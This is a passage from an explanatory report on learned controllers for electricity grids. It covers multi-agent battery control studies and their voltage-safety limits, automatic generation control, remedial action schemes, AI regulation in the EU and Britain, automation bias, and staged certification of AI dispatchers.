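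Zhou and colleagues tested GradMAP with 10 agents on a 13-bus network, 100 on a 124-bus network and 1,000 on a 123-bus network. The largest test had 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators, and training took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. The researchers trained the agents on a year of real demand, price and weather data and tested them on the following January. Costs were about 12 per cent lower than under an undemanding baseline that left batteries idle and ran generators at full power.

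On one test day, agents trained without the voltage penalty went outside the voltage limits of 0.95 and 1.05 per unit by up to 0.0362 per unit. Agents trained with the penalty had a worst violation of 0.0095 per unit, but the day's cost rose from $4,452 to $4,724. They would still have failed a specification that requires voltage to stay within the limits.

The design guarantees only that the devices stay within their own limits. Each neural network outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the software scales to the device's power range, so no agent can exceed what its device can deliver. The voltage results come entirely from simulation. Hussain and colleagues warn that penalty methods of this kind often produce unsafe actions without extensive tuning, and that they offer assurance of safety only once training has converged. Their own design adds a second set of agents to correct actions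 that a classifier predicts will be unsafe, and they derive probabilistic "soft-guarantees" for it.

GradMAP also needs an accurate network model for training, and the researchers assume that its users have one. If the model puts homes on the wrong phases, the agents will learn to protect a network that differs from the real one. Each agent can measure the voltage at its own home, but its response to that voltage will still be based on the wrong model.

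The lack of communication also makes a runtime check harder, because the voltage depends on what all the homes do together and no monitor receives their choices before they act. Operating envelopes could solve this. The network company would calculate a safe range for each home in advance, and a simple device at the home would block anything outside it. The proof would then cover the envelopes and would hold however the agents behaved. Zhou and colleagues do not include such a check.

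### Data centres as a frequency service

SAGEflex's other listed output concerns much larger loads, data centres that run AI. They could support grid frequency by quickly lowering the power limits on their graphics processors. According to Oxford University Innovation's page *GridFlexDC*, which offers the method to companies, frequency services need a response in less than a second, and Britain called on less than 1 per cent of the contracted capacity in 2024. A data centre might therefore earn money from the service while rarely slowing its work.

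*Multiscale Power-Grid Intelligence for AI Data Centres*, by GradMAP's lead author, Zhou, presents tests in which one processor and a group of 50 followed a changing power signal, with a new limit every half-second. The group followed it more smoothly than the single processor. This is promising, but providers of Dynamic Containment must start responding within 0.55 seconds. If frequency fell just after an update, almost all of that time could pass before the next one. A guarantee would also need an upper bound on how far actual power could differ from requested power, whatever the processors are computing.

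*Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) reports that a system cut its power use by up to 40 per cent in less than a minute while running dozens of realistic AI tasks. That is too slow to stop a sudden fall in frequency, but it could help in the minutes that follow.

### Learning the network from data

Mylonas and colleagues try to do without the network company's model. They fit a linear formula that predicts the voltage at every bus from the buildings' conditions and proposed actions. If the formula predicts a voltage violation, a safety layer replaces the proposed actions with the closest set that the formula predicts to be safe.

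The test used a 33-bus network where five buildings had solar panels and batteries and could cut their demand. In one simulated week, the method caused no voltage violations, while two methods that used only penalties caused one and three. Its net benefit was 12 per cent below that of an optimiser with perfect knowledge of the future, compared with 15 and 16 per cent for the other two.

The paper says there are zero voltage violations "by design", but the design ensures only that the predicted voltage stays within the limits. The average prediction error was 0.00138 per unit. When the safety layer adjusts an action so that the predicted voltage is exactly at a limit, even an error of that size in the wrong direction puts the actual voltage outside the limits. Tightening the limits by the largest possible error would fix this, but the largest error can't be determined from the average.

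The method also depends partly on a model. The researchers used power flow calculations on the test network to produce the training data, including voltages at all 33 buses. On a real network, the buildings' owners would need measurements from every bus they want to protect. The safety layer also considers all the buildings' proposals at once, so some system has to collect them.

### Guaranteed schedules for devices

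*LOOP-MAC* (Li, Ruda and Mohammadi, 2023) proves the narrower claim that every device in a virtual power plant receives a schedule it can carry out. Each agent's neural network outputs a change to a schedule known to be feasible. If the change would break any limit, the software shrinks it until the new schedule meets every limit.

Suppose a battery can deliver at most 5 kW and has 6 kWh left, and the neural network outputs 8 kW for the first hour and 4 kW for the second. The first hour's output is 1.6 times the power limit, and the total of 12 kWh is twice the stored energy. Dividing both hourly outputs by 2, the larger of the two ratios, gives 4 kW and 2 kW, which satisfies both limits. This works however badly the neural network is trained, as long as the limits are linear and the starting schedule is strictly inside them.

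Meeting the plant's promised total is harder, because it depends on all the agents. After five rounds of messages, each agent estimates the remaining shortfall or excess and mixes its schedule with other schedules known to be feasible. The mixture is also feasible, because the set of feasible schedules is convex. In a simulation with 100 agents, this cut the average gap between promised and delivered power from 5.1 to 0.75 per cent. On a separate set of cases the gap was 1.13 per cent, and the adjustment widened it in about a tenth of them.

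Li and colleagues call the set of outputs an agent can deliver its flexibility envelope. Unlike an operating envelope, it does not account for the network, so all six batteries on one phase of the example street could be within their flexibility envelopes while the voltage reached 265 volts.

| Study | Largest test | Device limits | Voltage limits | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,000 homes, 123 buses | Power range holds by design | Exceeded by up to 0.0095 per unit on one test day | Accurate network model for training |
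| Mylonas and colleagues | 5 buildings, 33 buses | Power range holds by design | No violations in one simulated week | Accurate voltage predictions at every bus |
| Li and colleagues | 100 agents, no network | Proven | Not modelled | Linear device limits and correct device data |

None of the three proves that voltages on a real street would stay within their limits.

### Harder to model, easier to try

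The transmission grid is a better target for a safety proof than a local distribution network. Its phases are balanced, it has many more measurements and far fewer devices, and its operator knows which lines connect to which substations. To prove a local network safe, a company would first have to find out which phase each home is on.

However, the need for automation is greater on local networks, because nobody dispatches the batteries on an ordinary street, while NESO's control room already has engineers and optimisers. PSAL Oxford cites an International Energy Agency estimate that flexible electricity use could save $270 billion worldwide in network upgrades by 2040. That figure covers every kind of smart control, including simple timers, so learned agents could account for only part of it.

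Local networks also have a safer fallback than the national grid, which cannot stop balancing. A home battery can usually stop charging or discharging without harm, and heat pumps and car chargers can pause for a while, though not all night.

A failure on one street also affects only dozens of homes, so a company could learn from real operation. By running the same controller on many streets, it could collect evidence faster than anyone could about a national grid. A year without a violation on 1,000 streets would show with 95 per cent confidence that violations happen less than once in about 330 years on any one street, provided that the streets were independent and typical.

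But streets that run the same software are not independent, because they may receive the same faulty update or respond to the same price. In GradMAP's test without the voltage penalty, the agents together cut demand or raised output during the afternoon price peak. If 360,000 home batteries of 5 kW each stopped exporting at the same moment, Britain would lose 1,800 MW, as much as the largest single loss its security standard allows for. A company could keep failures local by limiting how many homes use the same controller and by installing updates on a few streets at a time.

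## Automatic control, operators and regulators

Somebody has to give an AI system permission to act, whether it controls home batteries or a national grid. Grids already contain machines that act without a human approving each action, and the conditions under which engineers accepted them suggest what would be required of an AI dispatcher.

### Automatic generation control

In North America and continental Europe, many operators share one alternating-current grid, and each has to balance its own area. Between dispatch instructions, software called automatic generation control (AGC) does this. It calculates the area control error:

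ACE = (Nₐ − Nₛ) − 10B(fₐ − fₛ)

Here Nₐ and Nₛ are the area's actual and scheduled net exports in megawatts, and fₐ and fₛ are the actual and scheduled frequencies. The frequency bias B is a negative number that reflects how many megawatts the area should contribute for each 0.1 Hz fall in frequency. The North American formula also corrects for meter errors.

Suppose an area with a bias of −50 is scheduled to export 200 MW but exports only 150 MW, and frequency on a 60 Hz grid has dropped to 59.98 Hz. Its ACE is −50 − 10 = −60 MW, so it is 60 MW short. In a neighbouring area with the same bias, generators have automatically raised their output by 10 MW to support frequency, and exports are 10 MW above schedule. That area's ACE is 10 − 10 = 0. AGC therefore adjusts generation only in the area that caused the shortage.

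The software repeats the calculation every few seconds and signals generators to raise or lower their output slightly. Nobody approves each signal, but AGC can adjust only the units that operators have assigned to it, within a set range and no faster than a set rate. It doesn't control which power stations are switched on, and operators can suspend it at any time. Great Britain has no alternating-current link to a neighbour, so only the frequency term would remain in the formula. NESO relies on the automatic response and manually dispatched reserve described earlier.

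A small range is easy to check in advance. In the three-bus example, suppose the operator schedules 140 MW at A and 100 MW at B, and lets AGC move A by up to 10 MW either way as the town's demand changes. The dispatch meets the N-1 rule with A at either 130 MW or 150 MW. Under the DC model, flows change in proportion to output, so every setting in between is secure too. Leaving AGC this room costs £400 an hour more than scheduling A at its limit of 150 MW.

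### Remedial action schemes

A remedial action scheme detects a specified event and responds with a fixed action, such as disconnecting a power station or a group of customers. In the three-bus example, a scheme that disconnected 50 MW of generation at A as soon as line A–C failed would allow A to produce 200 MW and B 40 MW. After the disconnection, line A–B would carry 150 MW, its limit, and reserve at B would replace the lost generation. The operator would save £2,000 an hour, less the cost of the reserve, compared with the cheapest dispatch that is secure without the scheme.

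The scheme can go wrong in two ways. If A–C fails and the scheme does nothing, A–B carries a third more than its limit. If the scheme acts when there is no fault, the grid needlessly loses 50 MW.

The North American standard, PRC-012-2, deals with both. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) approved it, and NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) gives the requirements, which are lighter for schemes that cannot cause serious harm:

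- Before a scheme enters service, its owner must submit the design to the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid. The coordinator normally has four months to review it, and the owner must resolve any problems to obtain approval.
- At least every five years, planners must check that the scheme still works and does not interfere with other automatic systems.
- If a single faulty component sets the scheme off by mistake, the grid must stay stable and within its limits, without cascading failures.
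- If a single component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still perform as well as the planning standard requires.
- The owner must analyse every operation, and every failure to operate, within 120 days.
- The owner must test the scheme at least every six years.

To meet the fourth requirement, the owner in the example might install a second relay. If each relay independently fails once in 1,000 faults, both fail together once in a million. A logic error shared by both relays would cancel this benefit.

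Planners repeat the evaluation because the grid changes. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2015), an early draft of the standard, explains that new lines or operating conditions can change how well a scheme works and how it affects the rest of the grid.

Automatic protection schemes helped cause the blackout of 8 September 2011 in southern California and Arizona, even though their equipment worked. After a 500,000-volt line in Arizona tripped, power took other routes to San Diego. About ten minutes later, a scheme near the Mexican border disconnected generators to protect a local line, which pushed more power on to the remaining route from the north. A separate scheme at the San Onofre nuclear power station then cut that route, and the San Diego area's grid collapsed. About 2.7 million customers lost power. The official inquiry found that the utilities had not properly coordinated the schemes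 with each other or with other protection. Testing each scheme separately would not have revealed the danger, because each followed its own logic correctly.

### What a learned dispatcher lacks

AGC and remedial action schemes are acceptable largely because they have a narrow scope, fixed logic, testable behaviour and an accountable owner. A learned dispatcher could match some of these properties more easily than others.

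Ownership is the easiest, since a regulator can assign it, though it still has to choose the right body. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, recall that FERC ruled an earlier version of the standard unenforceable, partly because it gave duties to inappropriate regional bodies.

Developers can also keep a neural network's logic fixed by no longer training it, but then it can't adapt as the grid changes. Under PRC-012-2, any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting errors requires a new review. If developers retrained a dispatcher every month under the same rule, and each review took the full four months, the coordinator would always have four reviews under way. A regulator could avoid this by reviewing the runtime monitor and its limits instead, since these don't have to change when the neural network does.

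Testing is the hardest to match. Engineers can try all 1,024 input combinations of a scheme with ten on/off inputs, but a national dispatcher has thousands of inputs that can take any value. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) describes AI systems as impossible to test fully or explain completely. That is fair for a system that runs a whole country's grid, but slightly too strong in general, because verifiers have found the exact worst case for some learned dispatch systems on small grids. A formal certificate could replace exhaustive testing for a national dispatcher if its authority is narrow enough that someone can find one.

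### Who answers for an instruction

In North America, the people who operate the transmission grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and keep through further training. Generators and other companies must follow these operators' instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, physically impossible or illegal. NERC also requires training on equipment that acts automatically. In its petition for the PER-006-1 standard, NERC proposed that companies train the relevant staff on protection systems and remedial action schemes.

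In Great Britain, the main legal duties fall on NESO as a licensed company. Its control engineers must balance the grid economically while complying with the security standard, and NESO trains them. Generators must follow valid instructions, with exceptions for reasons such as safety.

Contracts usually limit what generators and customers can recover from the system operator for a wrong instruction, so the main consequence may be a regulator's investigation, like the one into Red Eléctrica. Ofgem can fine a licensed company up to 10 per cent of its turnover. In North America, penalties for breaching a reliability standard can exceed $1 million a day.

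Replacing an engineer with software doesn't remove this responsibility. Under Ofgem's guidance, an organisation remains accountable for the consequences of the AI it uses. It might try to recover its losses from the supplier, but it would first need to find out what went wrong. A certificate and a reliable log would help. If the checker accepted an invalid certificate, the checker was at fault. If the certificate was valid but a line still overloaded, the model or its data were probably wrong. If the software exceeded the certified limits, the monitor failed to stop it. Different people may be responsible for each part, so the operator's contracts should assign liability before the software goes into service.

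### Rules for AI in electricity

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, including ways to help people avoid relying too much on the system's output. Developers can generally assess their own compliance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

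It is unclear whether a learned dispatcher is a safety component. The Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so it could cover a dispatcher. However, the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. The grid needs its dispatcher to operate, so the dispatcher might fall outside the category. The runtime monitor clearly protects the grid, but if it is a simple hand-written checker, it may not count as AI. A narrow reading of the Act could therefore exclude both the dispatcher and the monitor.

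The Act does not govern NESO's operation of the British grid. Ofgem considers its existing rules adequate for AI and offers guidance on good practice instead of new obligations. The May 2026 edition of the guidance covers AI that controls physical equipment, with batteries and emergency dispatch as examples. Ofgem warns that a mistaken shutdown could start a cascade, and recommends "wraparound systems and guardrails" to keep the whole system in a safe state. It expects the surrounding system to provide much of the overall reliability, because the AI component's uncertainty may be impossible to determine. These safeguards resemble the monitor and backup proposed for guaranteed-safe AI.

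Ofgem is still developing ways to assess such systems. Companies can discuss a proposed use with independent experts in its AI Reg Lab, but taking part does not count as authorisation (*AI Reg Lab*, 2026). Ofgem has also proposed a technical sandbox for testing AI before live use, and in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* it asks for views on further good practice guidance.

The government is considering greater autonomy too. The terms of reference for its independent review, *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025), mention the prospect of "autonomous grids". Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, led the review. Her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) drew on more than 80 survey responses and 40 interviews. Her final report, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, published on 8 September 2026, recommends clear governance for increasing autonomy.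 That day, the government also published *Vision for an AI enabled clean energy system* (2026), a call for evidence to inform a national strategy.

### How operators use advice

For now, the usual plan is for AI to advise and a person to decide. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that give operators recommendations to help them decide faster "during critical moments". Operators also have the least time to check a recommendation at those moments.

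Between April and June 2025, NESO built a prototype of an AI-assisted control room. According to NESO's *AI First design discovery and prototyping*, workshops and tests showed that staff trust AI more when they can see an explanation and trace it to the source data. NESO also concluded that the software should raise useful alerts itself instead of waiting for questions, as a chatbot does. These design lessons are sensible, but NESO does not report measuring whether engineers made better decisions with the prototype.

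More trust helps only if the advice deserves it. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that merely justify a result from those that give people evidence they can test. For example, an operator can easily accept "battery chosen to relieve congestion", but can check "this instruction reduces the flow on A–B from 158 to 149 MW" against a power flow calculation and, afterwards, a meter.

Research on other kinds of automation gives reason for caution. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Trained control engineers may be more careful than these participants,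 but they work under time pressure. An engineer who has 30 seconds to approve 50 battery instructions has 0.6 seconds for each, so the approval can be little more than a formality.

Oversight can also get worse as the software gets better. If an engineer reviews 200 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, an error appears about every five days. At one in 100,000, an error appears about every 500 days, and the engineer gets almost no practice at spotting one. Ofgem asks companies to consider both too much and too little confidence in AI, and the possible loss of human skills.

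### From shadow running to bounded autonomy

Al-Refai and colleagues recommend graded certification like that used in aviation and car safety, with stronger evidence required for riskier uses. For grid dispatch, the grades could follow the amount of authority the software has:

| Stage | Evidence a regulator could ask for | What a certificate would add |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the software makes proposals that nobody carries out | At least a year of proposals compared with actual dispatch, including stormy days | Cover for modelled faults that did not happen that year |
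| Advice: an engineer approves each proposal | Simulator trials with deliberate errors and realistic time limits | An independent check of limits that a person cannot calculate in time |
| Bounded autonomy: the software acts within a small range | Tests of the monitor, the backup and unintended actions, and analysis of every failure | Proof that every action in the range is secure in the model |
| Wider autonomy: the range grows | A new review, with evidence from operation in the smaller range | Proof for the larger range before anyone uses it |

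Shadow running can't show how generators and traders would respond to the software's proposals, because those proposals never take effect. A regulator could therefore ask for a limited live trial and simulations in which firms try to exploit the software.

Software that only advises operators can already save money. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports that an independent review found that forecasts from the start-up Open Climate Fix have halved NESO's solar forecasting errors and save £30 million a year in reserve costs, about 1 per cent of the annual cost of balancing. A company that wants its software to act autonomously should have to show how much more that would save.

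At the advice stage, the regulator should test the engineer and the software together. If engineers catch all of 60 planted errors, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than 5 per cent of similar ones. The trial should also include proposals with valid certificates that rely on a wrong line rating or a faulty meter. A certificate might make engineers less likely to question those proposals, so the screen should show the proof's assumptions as well as its result.

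AGC is a good precedent for bounded autonomy. NESO could let the software adjust the output of a group of batteries by up to 50 MW above or below a plan that an engineer has approved, but only while the measurements are recent and the network matches the certified model. The rules for remedial action schemes suggest also testing whether the grid stays secure if the software mistakenly makes the largest permitted change, and if it does nothing. The regulator would also need to check the combined effect of all such systems, because the schemes in 2011 were dangerous in combination.

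The software would be most likely to leave its permitted range during a storm or after several faults, when engineers are already busy, so they should not have to take over dispatch within seconds. The backup could hold the last secure plan while automatic response covers small imbalances, but only as long as that plan remains safe. Engineers would also need to run the grid without the software regularly, perhaps one shift in ten, so that they can still do so in an emergency.
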